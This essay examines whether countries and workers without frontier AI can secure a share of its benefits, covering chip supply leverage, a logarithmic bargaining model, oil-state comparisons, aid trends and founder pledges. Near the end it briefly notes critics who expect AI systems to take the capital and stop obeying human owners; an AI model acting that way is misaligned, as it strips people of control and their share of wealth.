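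Britain and France also have nuclear weapons. In a post for Forethought, Tom Davidson recommends that middle powers maintain a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He doesn't want anyone to use it, but thinks it would give these countries more leverage in later talks about binding a dominant United States.

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but nobody would believe a British threat to start a nuclear war over access to a model. Britain also relies on American-made missiles for its submarines. Most middle powers, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, have no nuclear weapons of their own.

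### Researchers, workers and voters

AI researchers know how to build frontier models, and they take that knowledge with them when they change employers. Leicht calls hiring them "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He warns that this option may soon disappear, because AI companies increasingly isolate their teams from one another and AI systems are doing more of the work.

Employees have the most leverage when they act together and can get jobs elsewhere. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. But the employees were demanding his return and had not asked for a fairer division of AI's benefits. Many also owned a stake in the company, so it isn't obvious that they would strike to have its profits shared more widely.

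Concessions to employees may not last either. In 2018, after thousands of its workers protested a military AI contract, Google decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025, it dropped that commitment.

Workers in other industries have also won contract terms on AI. In 2025, American video game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. The strike hurt employers because they still needed the performers. Workers have much less leverage when their employers have an adequate AI substitute.

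Voters in a democracy can elect a government that taxes AI companies, or oppose the data centres those companies need. Leicht's budget for a joint frontier project gives a rough idea of what their consent might cost. It sets aside $80 billion of about $500 billion for measures such as electricity subsidies, direct payments to people the project harms, and money for regions that host data centres. Voters in California and Texas can put this kind of pressure on American developers, but Kenyan voters cannot.

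### Bargaining for access or building a rival

Davidson advises middle powers to use their leverage to secure continued access to American AI. He mainly means democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but thinks the United States needs these countries' help to beat China. He argues that in return they should demand the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refuses, he thinks they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

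Davidson also suggests ways to make the United States lose more if it cuts middle powers off from AI. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies, and use so much AI that its makers would lose a great deal by cutting them off. They could also build factories, robots and batteries, which become more useful when combined with powerful AI. He has further proposals for binding the leading state if these measures fail.

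Davidson hopes that access alone might keep these countries economically important. To earn money from AI, a drug company needs laboratories, factories, skilled staff and suppliers as well as a model. If competition keeps AI prices low, most of the income will go to the owners of these other assets, most of which are outside the United States. But if one American company gets far ahead of its rivals, it can charge much more.

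Davidson's proposed threat to turn to China is hard to make believable. The Netherlands would have to lift its own ban on exporting the most advanced machines to China. If the MATCH Act passed, it might also have to defy American rules covering nearly everything ASML builds. Davidson concedes that the idea is far from anything politicians would consider now. The threat would also be weaker if the United States no longer feared losing to China.

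Leicht also favours access deals where they can work. In *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), Leicht and Ball argued that middle powers should compete at putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies. After the June cut-off, Leicht worked out what middle powers would need to build frontier models jointly, in case Washington proved too unreliable a supplier.

He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. The partners would set up a single company and spend about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275–300 billion would buy and house about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips. Another $65 billion would go to staff, since the company would have to match American pay without offering valuable shares. To discourage defections, members would commit most of their contributions in advance, with no way to withdraw them.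 If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch.

The United States could stop the project by refusing to sell it chips. Leicht proposes that the partners respond by withholding EUV machines and other supplies, which he calls a "coercion shield". He thinks this is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as a weapon, because all the partners would back it and it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as the US government. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the sale, since it could lose a large customer and supplies it depends on. The partners would also be making a modest demand, that Nvidia be free to keep selling to them.

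Davidson thinks it would be very hard for middle powers to catch up, and advises them not to try. Leicht thinks access deals are better as long as Washington can be expected to keep them. He fears a scenario in which frontier AI is militarily and economically decisive and no economic interest reliably restrains the American president. A middle power could then lose access at any time, so it would need its own frontier model.

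The two plans also rely on the same leverage. If the partners threaten to withhold EUV machines to be allowed to buy chips, they can't easily use the same threat to get access to American models. Leicht accepts that his project would stake nearly all of the partners' AI assets on one attempt.

He doubts that governments will make that attempt, and expects them to return to managing their dependence on American AI. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises his essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Neither plan has the backing of a government that has shown it will use its strongest leverage against Washington. Davidson's plan is easier to try in parts, because a country can host data centres and improve its factories without first raising $500 billion.

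### Countries with little to withhold

Neither plan offers much to Kenya. It has no essential chip company or nuclear deterrent, and it is a small market for expensive AI services. It can offer electricity and land, but so can many richer countries. The World Bank classes Kenya as a lower-middle-income country, so it isn't even among the poorest. For most low-income countries, premise 1 of the leverage argument is close to false, because they have little leverage to lose by waiting.

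A few countries without advanced AI have leverage through minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used mainly in batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and prices rose sharply. A low-income country can therefore gain leverage by controlling a material, though Congo was seeking a better price for cobalt, not access to AI. Few of the poorest countries dominate the supply of anything that AI developers need.

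American rivalry with China gives more countries without advanced AI something to bargain with. The United States wants other countries to adopt its technology and has created new financing programmes to help them do so, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. China offers cheap models and a voice in its new organisation. A poor country can compare the offers and ask for a better one. But it is still choosing between two foreign suppliers, and either could withdraw its offer if the rivalry eased.

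Coalitions help most when their members offer similar things. If ten African countries compete to host a data centre, the developer can choose the one that asks for the least. If they agree on minimum terms, such as free access for public hospitals, the developer has to meet them or build elsewhere. But countries that have nothing a developer wants will gain little by joining together.

Poorer countries could instead rely on a stronger partner. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use the size of its market to seek better terms for them as well as for itself. This would help them greatly, but the United States could offer India a generous separate deal that an Indian government would find hard to refuse.

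Poor countries have the same single vote as rich ones in the UN General Assembly, which in August 2025 created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on its governance. Poor countries can make their case there, but the Assembly can't order the United States to share a model or a company to share its profits. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, the two frontier AI states, can each veto them.

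Votes are more useful with governments that want something from the UN. For example, the Finnish and Norwegian organisers of the September call will need broad support if they want a new international institution on AI. None of the original signatories listed by the President of the Republic of Finland leads a low-income country. Poor countries could therefore offer their votes in return for funding, trained evaluators and seats on the governing body. Norway and Finland could provide much of this, but they have no frontier models, or profits from them, to share.

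## Why that leverage would shrink as AI advances

A country without advanced AI could lose leverage if AI developers stopped needing what it supplies. The Netherlands, for example, would lose leverage if American companies found a substitute for ASML's machines. A frontier state could also become so sure of winning the AI race that it no longer had reason to share the benefits as insurance against losing.

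These changes may happen at different times. The United States could be certain of beating China while it still depended on Dutch chipmaking machines, and AI could take over most office work while neither country was ahead. How long a country's leverage lasts therefore depends on whether it comes from something the country supplies or from doubt about who will win.

### How quickly AI could replace what others supply

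AI researchers may lose their leverage first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that researchers collectively refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They would have to organise soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI has automated their research.

Workers in poorer countries could lose leverage next. Boix warns in *AI and democracy* that companies may bring production back to rich countries and that emerging economies may deindustrialise quickly. This would weaken Kenya in a negotiation, since foreign firms would need it less and it would be worse off if it walked away.

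Suppliers of physical goods probably have longer. Most experts think China may need a decade to match the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into ten years, and at that pace China would need only one year. They expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow and expensive, which probably includes building machines as precise as ASML's. The Dutch lead could therefore last anywhere from one to ten years, which makes it hard for the government to decide when to bargain.

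### Insurance between the two contenders

Forethought's March 2026 paper on early agreements contains a simple model of how uncertainty about who will win makes sharing attractive. Moorhouse announced the paper on the forum, under the username "finm", in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026).

The United States wins the race with probability p, and otherwise China wins. The winner holds 10,000 units of resources and the loser has 1. The model measures the value of resources by their base-10 logarithm, so winning is worth 4, because 10,000 is 10 to the power of 4, and losing is worth 0. At even odds, each country would therefore settle for a certain 100 units.

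The race is therefore worth 4p to the United States on average. A guaranteed amount of resources is worth just as much if its logarithm is also 4p, so the United States would accept 10^(4p) units for certain instead of racing. China would accept 10^(4(1−p)). Whatever is left of the 10,000 units after both have received these minimum amounts is the gain from a deal:

gain = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

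The table shows the gain for the four values of p in Forethought's paper. The last column is an added calculation that assumes the two countries split the gain equally, as the developer and the chip supplier do in the earlier example.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal | China's total after an equal split of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
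| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 3,011 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 1,846 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 440 |

Most of the fall in leverage comes late. On these numbers, the United States would rather take half of everything than race until its chance of winning passed about 92 per cent, so the two countries could wait through quite a large shift in the odds and still find a deal worth making.

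Waiting still lowers the expected gain from a deal. It brings news about who is ahead, but neither side can predict whom the news will favour, so the average of the possible future odds equals today's odds. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance now and in a year will have either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal probability. (The paper proves the general result, but this example isn't in it.) The gain from a deal is 8,409 units today. It would rise to 9,353 if the chance fell to 70 per cent, but fall to 6,016 if the chance rose to 90. The possible fall in the gain is much larger than the possible rise, so the average gain a year from now is only 7,685. The same holds for any starting odds, because the gain is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere.

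China, the weaker side, loses from delay. With an equal split of the gain, it would get 4,211 units today. In a year it would get either 4,692 or 3,011, a prospect worth only 3,759 to it because it dislikes risk. The United States would get 5,789 today, but waiting a year is worth 6,091 to it, so it would rather wait. China can change that preference by offering the United States a larger share now. If the United States gets 6,150 units and China keeps 3,850, both do better than they would by waiting. Forethought's paper reaches the same conclusion in general terms. The leader may hold out, but the weaker side can compensate it for settling early, using the value that delay would have destroyed.

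This depends on both countries disliking risk. If a country valued its ten-thousandth unit as much as its first, even odds of winning would be worth about 5,000 units to it. The two countries' minimum demands would then add up to all the resources, so neither would gain from a deal.

In the model, both sides also agree on the odds. If each instead believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, or 12,619 between them, when there are only 10,000 to divide. Waiting could help such rivals, since a few setbacks might make one of them more realistic. The case for an early deal is therefore strongest when American and Chinese officials roughly agree on the odds. It also depends on the winner keeping its word.

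### A country with almost no chance of winning

The model leaves out the other 190 or so countries. The figures in this part, which extend the model to those countries, are not Forethought's. Suppose a third country has a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. The race is worth 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 to it, so it would give up its chance for 10^0.004, or about 1.01 units. It would get 1 unit by losing, so its leverage from uncertainty about the winner is worth only about 0.01 units out of 10,000.

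The contenders might pay more than that to remove the risk. If they had agreed to 5,000 units each, a 0.1 per cent chance that someone else would take everything would reduce the value of each share to about 4,958. Between them, they would then pay up to 85 units to remove that chance, which is still less than 1 per cent of the total. Kenya's real chance of winning is also far below 0.1 per cent.

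*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the superpower wins the AI race. For the strategy to work, the superpower would have to win without losing control of its AI. The middle power would then depend on the superpower's gratitude, unless it had obtained firm terms beforehand.

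An ally can get better terms if its support affects who wins. Suppose the United States has even odds of winning and Dutch support would raise them to 60 per cent. By the model's logic, the United States would promise up to 7,846 of the 10,000 units it would get by winning. If it already had a 99 per cent chance and Dutch support made victory certain, it would promise at most 880. These are upper limits, and the Dutch would probably get much less. But a supplier can lose leverage even while its product remains irreplaceable, if the buyer would probably win without it.

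This supports Davidson's advice that middle powers should bargain while the United States needs them to beat China. He warns in his post for Forethought that their leverage will shrink the longer they wait to seek limits on American power, because the United States will have pulled further ahead. His advice doesn't help Kenya, which can't win the race or do much to change its outcome. Kenya needs something that developers would want even if there were no race, such as a site for a data centre.

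### Opportunities that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more generally which problems people can leave until they have superintelligent AI to help. They think some can wait. For example, researchers gain little by searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far faster. Dividing power is different, because people could use a less capable AI to seize a country or an AI company and then control the more capable system that might have restored the balance.

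Rules made early can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that governments would probably reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A country that stays out of the first talks on AI may have to accept rules that others wrote.

Negotiations take years, and AI would not necessarily speed them up much. If technology were advancing at ten times its usual pace, a three-year treaty negotiation would span thirty years of ordinary technological change. A government that waited to negotiate until it could see the balance of power shifting would probably start too late.

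Countries may not notice their leverage shrinking, because each advance in AI can look modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear trigger to signal that very rapid progress has begun, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Countries that accept a delay in talks on AI's benefits could use a similar trigger as a deadline, set well before their leverage runs out. But they would need access to developers' internal figures to know when they had reached it.

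### Governments that no longer need their people

Citizens could lose leverage over their own governments in much the same way. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that dictatorship has been the normal form of government for most of history and is more likely than not to become so again. Industrialisation may have helped democracy spread because elites came to depend on ordinary people, who could strike, protest or resist conscription. If machines do the work and the fighting, elites will gain less by sharing power. They may also have more to fear from voters, because people who live on welfare payments have good reason to demand radical redistribution.

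Theories of this kind are hard to confirm. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* also credits industrialisation with giving citizens unusual leverage, but acknowledges that no account of what caused democracy is generally accepted. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the research on why elites agreed to extend the vote and found support for three explanations: greater equality made redistribution less threatening to the rich, governments needed willing soldiers and taxpayers for their wars, and employers needed educated workers. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars.

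Von Knebel thinks automation threatens all three. He is less convinced that fear of revolt led elites to share power, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, because a general strike doesn't require guns. He also cites work that describes reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as attempts to prevent unrest.

Even if these explanations are right, they concern only how people got the vote. People who already have it can use it to defend themselves, so they could lose their economic importance without losing their democracy, though it is unclear how well this would work. Von Knebel cites a study which found that prosperity makes a democracy less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but does not protect it once the slide has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that start sliding avoid breakdown.

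In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare states under advanced AI to today's oil states, which get most of their money without much help from their citizens. They argue that governments invest in people because educated, healthy workers pay more tax, and because discontented people can threaten a government's hold on power. A state funded by oil has less reason to build schools, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have even less, since AI would also staff its army and offices.

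Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people, though. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still work under advanced AI, because surveillance would let a government detect almost any threat and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising.

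*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, oversimplifies the comparison with oil states. It lists Oman among those where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality. A government can fund itself from resource income and still look after its people, but the leverage argument depends on whether they can make it do so.

Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and its people have done very well. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and working courts, before it found any oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

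This is some of the best evidence for settling questions of power early. Norwegians didn't need to know how much oil they had before they built institutions that could share the proceeds. That is encouraging for voters in today's democracies, who have a chance to do the same before AI companies become a main source of tax revenue. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards the share oil states get from their resources. But a democracy can survive a high share, as Norway has at 30 per cent.

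*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if nobody set out to take it. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* summarises the scenarios, people would voluntarily hand tasks to AI systems that did them better. Each decision might be sensible, but together they would mean that governments, companies and cultures no longer needed human participation. A country that refused could fall behind its rivals, so even a reluctant one might hand over the work.

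*Position* proposes that governments pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The revenue would make the state depend on AI companies instead of workers, which is the danger the paper describes. Citizens would be better protected if the same law gave them a right to the proceeds, as long as they still had courts and elections to defend that right.

### What could slow the loss of leverage

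Drago and Laine expect progress to be gradual, because slow advances in robotics will delay changes to the physical economy. They also think the first developer whose AI can improve itself won't automatically gain an overwhelming lead. If they are right, the race will stay open longer, and the United States and China will have more time to make the kind of deal in Forethought's model. But companies can replace workers gradually too, and Drago and Laine still expect most people to lose their bargaining power.

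A slower transition would give those people time to organise. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* quotes Miranda Bogen of the AI Governance Lab, who says popular resistance often follows severe economic disruption. The economist Tyler Cowen also predicts strong resistance to automation. Resistance could win people a lot, but only if they act while employers and governments still need them. Earlier waves of automation may be a poor guide to how long that need will last. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that AI automates thinking, has uses across the economy and can spread worldwide.

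Competition between developers is another reason for hope, because if several companies sell similar models, none of them can charge much. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in late 2022 it cost $20 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with one of OpenAI's leading models. By early 2025, a faster and better model cost about 4 cents, a 500-fold drop. Kenya could benefit a great deal from cheap models even if they were two years old.

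Low prices don't help a country that isn't allowed to buy, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models found in June 2026. American developers compete with one another, but the same government has authority over all of them, so a Chinese supplier is worth more to a foreign buyer than another American one.

Published weights offer the best protection against being cut off, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own computers. Barczentewicz estimated that one of the best Chinese models lagged five to six months behind American models, but that estimate covered only American models the public had been able to use. The gap with restricted models such as Mythos was presumably larger. A country also needs chips to run a downloaded model, and most of the world's supercomputing capacity is in the United States and China. In addition, nothing obliges Chinese companies to keep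 publishing their weights.

A six-month lag would also matter more if progress sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world can run is growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would let the leader run five times as many systems. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, the same lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A hospital could tolerate being that far behind, but an army facing an opponent with five more years of weapons research would have a serious problem, and so would its government's negotiators.

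The last objection is that AI companies may not keep most of the gains. Davidson hopes that much of the income will go to owners of factories and laboratories outside the United States, partly because companies that develop general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of their value. Yet in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, he suggests that by default the United States could end up producing 99 per cent of the world's output.

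Which of these happens depends largely on how long factories and skilled labour stay scarce. If robots can build more robots and factories cheaply, today's factory owners will lose their advantage. Drago and Laine expect land and energy to hold their value, but they also think AI companies will try to take over the businesses that now buy from them. Even if Davidson's hope comes true, the gains will go to owners. A factory in Nairobi may belong to investors in London, and a South Korean chip company could keep its bargaining power for years after South Korean office workers lose theirs.

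## Whether those who hold advanced AI would share without pressure

A country or worker with no leverage and no stake in the AI economy will get whatever the holders of advanced AI choose to give. Premise 3 of the leverage argument is that this will be less than an acceptable share. Optimists reply that AI will make its holders so rich that they will share generously without pressure.

### Why generosity might be nearly free

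*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could create enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Anyone who controlled that much wealth could support everybody else with a small fraction of it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough to provide great comfort to everyone whose work had lost its value. Private charity could also do this.

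Forethought's model of the AI race measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale. Forethought doesn't apply this scale to gifts, but doing so gives a rough estimate of how little the winner would need to care about another country to share with it. Suppose the United States has won the race and holds 10,000 units of resources, worth 4 to it on that scale, while Kenya holds 1 unit, worth 0. If the United States gives Kenya 100 units, it loses about 0.004 and Kenya gains about 2.0. The gift makes sense to an American government even if it gives Kenya's welfare only about 0.2 per cent of the weight it gives its own.

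But a government with a weight of 0.2 per cent would only just prefer giving 100 units to giving nothing. It would most like to give about 21, because the first few units help Kenya far more than later ones. It would need a weight of about 1 per cent to prefer giving 100 units to any other amount.

| Gift to Kenya | Loss to the US | Gain to Kenya | Weight at which the gift beats giving nothing | Weight at which the US would choose this gift |
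|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 3.7 | 8% | 100% |

The last column is the better guide to what a holder would do. A government that cares about Kenya 1 per cent as much as about itself leaves Kenya with about 1 per cent of the total. It would split everything equally only if it cared about Kenya as much as about itself.

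There are also about 190 countries to help. Giving each 10 units would take 1,900 units from the United States, a loss of about 0.09. If its concern for each country adds up, a weight of 0.05 per cent per country is enough. But people's sympathy seldom grows in proportion to the number in need. If the United States cared only about how the average country was doing, the weight would have to be about 9 per cent.

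All these figures depend on the holder caring at least a little about other people. A holder who doesn't will share nothing, even if sharing would take very little of what they have.

They also assume that the holder wants things it can have enough of. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible may value the last unit as much as the first. If 10,000 units are again worth 4 to such a person, giving away 100 reduces that value by 0.04, about nine times as much as before, and giving away 5,000 reduces it by 2 instead of 0.3. The person would still lose fairly little by making small gifts, but much more by making large ones.

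The argument depends most on the assumption that the holder doesn't care about relative power. Suppose the United States instead measures its success by how many times richer it is than the recipient. Giving away 100 units reduces that ratio from 10,000 to 98, or from 4 to about 2 on the logarithmic scale. That is a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.004 if it cared only about its own wealth. American officials don't worry about Kenya catching up, so Kenya might still receive the gift, but they do worry about China.

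### What rich countries have given so far

Rich countries can already help much poorer people at little cost to themselves. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set them a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Meeting the target would have required about $470 billion. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target.

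In 2024, aid from donor countries stood at 0.34 per cent of their national income. It fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record according to an OECD (2026) press release. The donors' economies grew by 1.7 per cent that year, so they had not become poorer. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. According to an OECD (2026) policy brief from June, aid fell faster than the organisation had projected a year earlier. The OECD will publish final figures for 2025 in December 2026, and expects aid to fall by a further 5.8 per cent in 2026.

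Donors also spent some of this money at home or for strategic reasons. About 13 per cent went on refugees inside the donor countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, counting loans and grants from EU institutions, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion. European governments helped Ukraine partly for the sake of their own security.

Still, the aid record is less damaging to the optimists than it looks, because donors who give little today could leave poor countries very well off if they became rich enough. Suppose a donor earns $50,000 a year and a recipient earns $1,000. On the logarithmic scale, another dollar is worth 50 times as much to the recipient, so a donor who gives a little and then stops is weighting the recipient's welfare at about 2 per cent of their own. With that weight, the United States in the example would give Kenya about 195 of its 10,000 units.

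The speed of the American cut is more worrying, because a country that depends on gifts needs its donor to stay generous. The United States more than halved its aid within a year, and the recipients could do little about it.

Sharing is also harder when supply is scarce. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022 and had shipped nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Rich governments had bought much of the early supply for their own people. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, halted vaccine exports in spring 2021 to fight its own outbreak.

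Poor countries eventually got many vaccines through COVAX, often for free. But rich governments could spare money more easily than early doses. The holders of advanced AI may likewise have plenty of money but too few chips. Kenya, for example, could then receive generous payments while its hospitals waited two years for a model that could protect them from the latest cyberattacks.

### Promises by AI founders and companies

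AI founders may be more generous than governments. In the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander tries to reassure well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give 10 per cent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

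Amodei has since gone further, writing in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their fortunes. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26 per cent of the company and committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

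These sums would more than support the optimists' argument if the donors paid them. But the Giving Pledge, unlike a binding windfall clause, has no legal force, and signatories can wait until they die to fulfil it. Donors also choose their own causes, and might spend everything on cancer research, which would benefit Kenyans but give Kenya's government no money to spend. And an American founder can't give Kenya access to a model if the US government forbids it.

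Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains why even founders who care about the poor might each keep their money. Suppose each of 100 founders values a dollar for the poor as much as 2 cents for themselves. None will give a dollar alone, since each would lose 98 cents' worth of value. But if all 100 agree to give a dollar, the poor receive $100, which each founder values at $2, so every founder gains if they can coordinate.

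Today's donors also still need other people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that someone who acts on highly unusual moral views risks disapproval and finds it harder to cooperate or trade with others. The essay also credits victims with much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty, which they achieved through persuasion, protest and strikes. A holder of advanced AI who needed nobody's labour or trade would have less reason to conform. Some of today's generosity may therefore be a response to pressure that advanced AI would remove.

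### The dispute over inequality after full automation

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if the rich were not much more generous than they are now. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow without limit. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work.

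At present, machines need workers to operate them. A carpenter gets little use from an extra hammer, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns its owner less and carpenters can charge more. This stops the rich from pulling ever further ahead just by saving. Once robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding robots without raising anyone's wages, and almost all income goes to the owners.

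Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the coefficient for incomes might be about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice rich people tend to save more, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that don't accept small investors, so the gap would probably keep widening.

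Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and employ underused workers more productively. If workers no longer matter, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Minerals and oil would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

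Trammell and Patel make this forecast on the assumption that "the rich do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic". They see a steeply progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Governments would find it hard to collect, because investors could build their next robots in a country with lower taxes. If capital earned 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. At 100 per cent, it would take a year. Kenya can't impose such a tax on American owners, so it would need the American government's help.

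The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the owners' share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly at every task, or capital would have to keep growing for ever. Rapid progress makes that growth harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete, and owners have to keep replacing them. The owners' share might settle at 60 or 70 per cent. In that case, taxing capital would reduce wages by leaving people with fewer machines to work with.

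If Albrecht is right, Kenyan workers will still be able to sell their labour. But workers' share of income would fall from around two-thirds today to perhaps 30 or 40 per cent. The rest would go to the owners of capital, and Kenya owns little of that capital.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they can satisfy every material desire. He also expects people to keep paying for things because a human made them. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and 200 years later only 1 per cent did, but people had found new and better-paid work. Thompson's point about human-made things is more persuasive than his point about ownership. Robots that could feed everyone would still belong to somebody, and as Zvi observes, very low prices don't help someone with no income.

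Several critics think the debate relies too heavily on today's property law. *On Owning Galaxies* mocks the idea that people will soon trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Zvi expects AI systems to end up with the capital unless something stops them, and Thompson finds it odd that such capable systems would still obey human owners. If they are right, a founder's pledge may be worthless because the founder will have nothing left to give, and the same may be true of a share of AI profits that Kenya had negotiated early.

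### Enough, a fair proportion, or independence

Much of the disagreement about premise 3 comes from different ideas of an acceptable share. A country might want enough for its people to live very well, a fair proportion of what AI produces, or continued independence from the countries that control the technology.

The optimists' argument is strongest for people who only want to live very well. Claire Dennis and colleagues report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Optimists expect AI to create so much wealth that a tiny part of it would lift all of these people out of poverty, so those who hold the AI would need to care about them only a little. Zvi says he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death, while other people owned galaxies. The main dangers are that the holders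 don't care at all or later change their minds.

Generosity is much less likely to produce fair shares. In the example, a weight of 2 per cent would make Kenya almost 200 times richer but leave it with 2 per cent of the total. Patel thinks such gaps are hard to justify even if ordinary people have incomes of $10 million a year. Thompson thinks people judge their lives by comparison with others, though he doesn't think this justifies heavy controls on capital.

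Voters in a rich democracy could still demand a larger share, but that would be a form of political pressure. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier after full automation, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. Kenyans, however, have no vote in American elections, so they could not demand a share this way.

Independence is the thing generosity is least likely to preserve, because someone who lives on gifts has to stay on good terms with the giver, however large the gifts are. A reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten warns that if people still controlled AI but no longer had work to bargain with, politics and law alone would set everyone's income. Between countries, the giver's politics and law would set the recipient's income. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit-sharing to pressure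 weaker ones into policies against their own interests. They also note that some American officials support wider access to American AI to counter rivals' influence. A government with that aim might give Kenya excellent models for years but would want to be able to switch them off.

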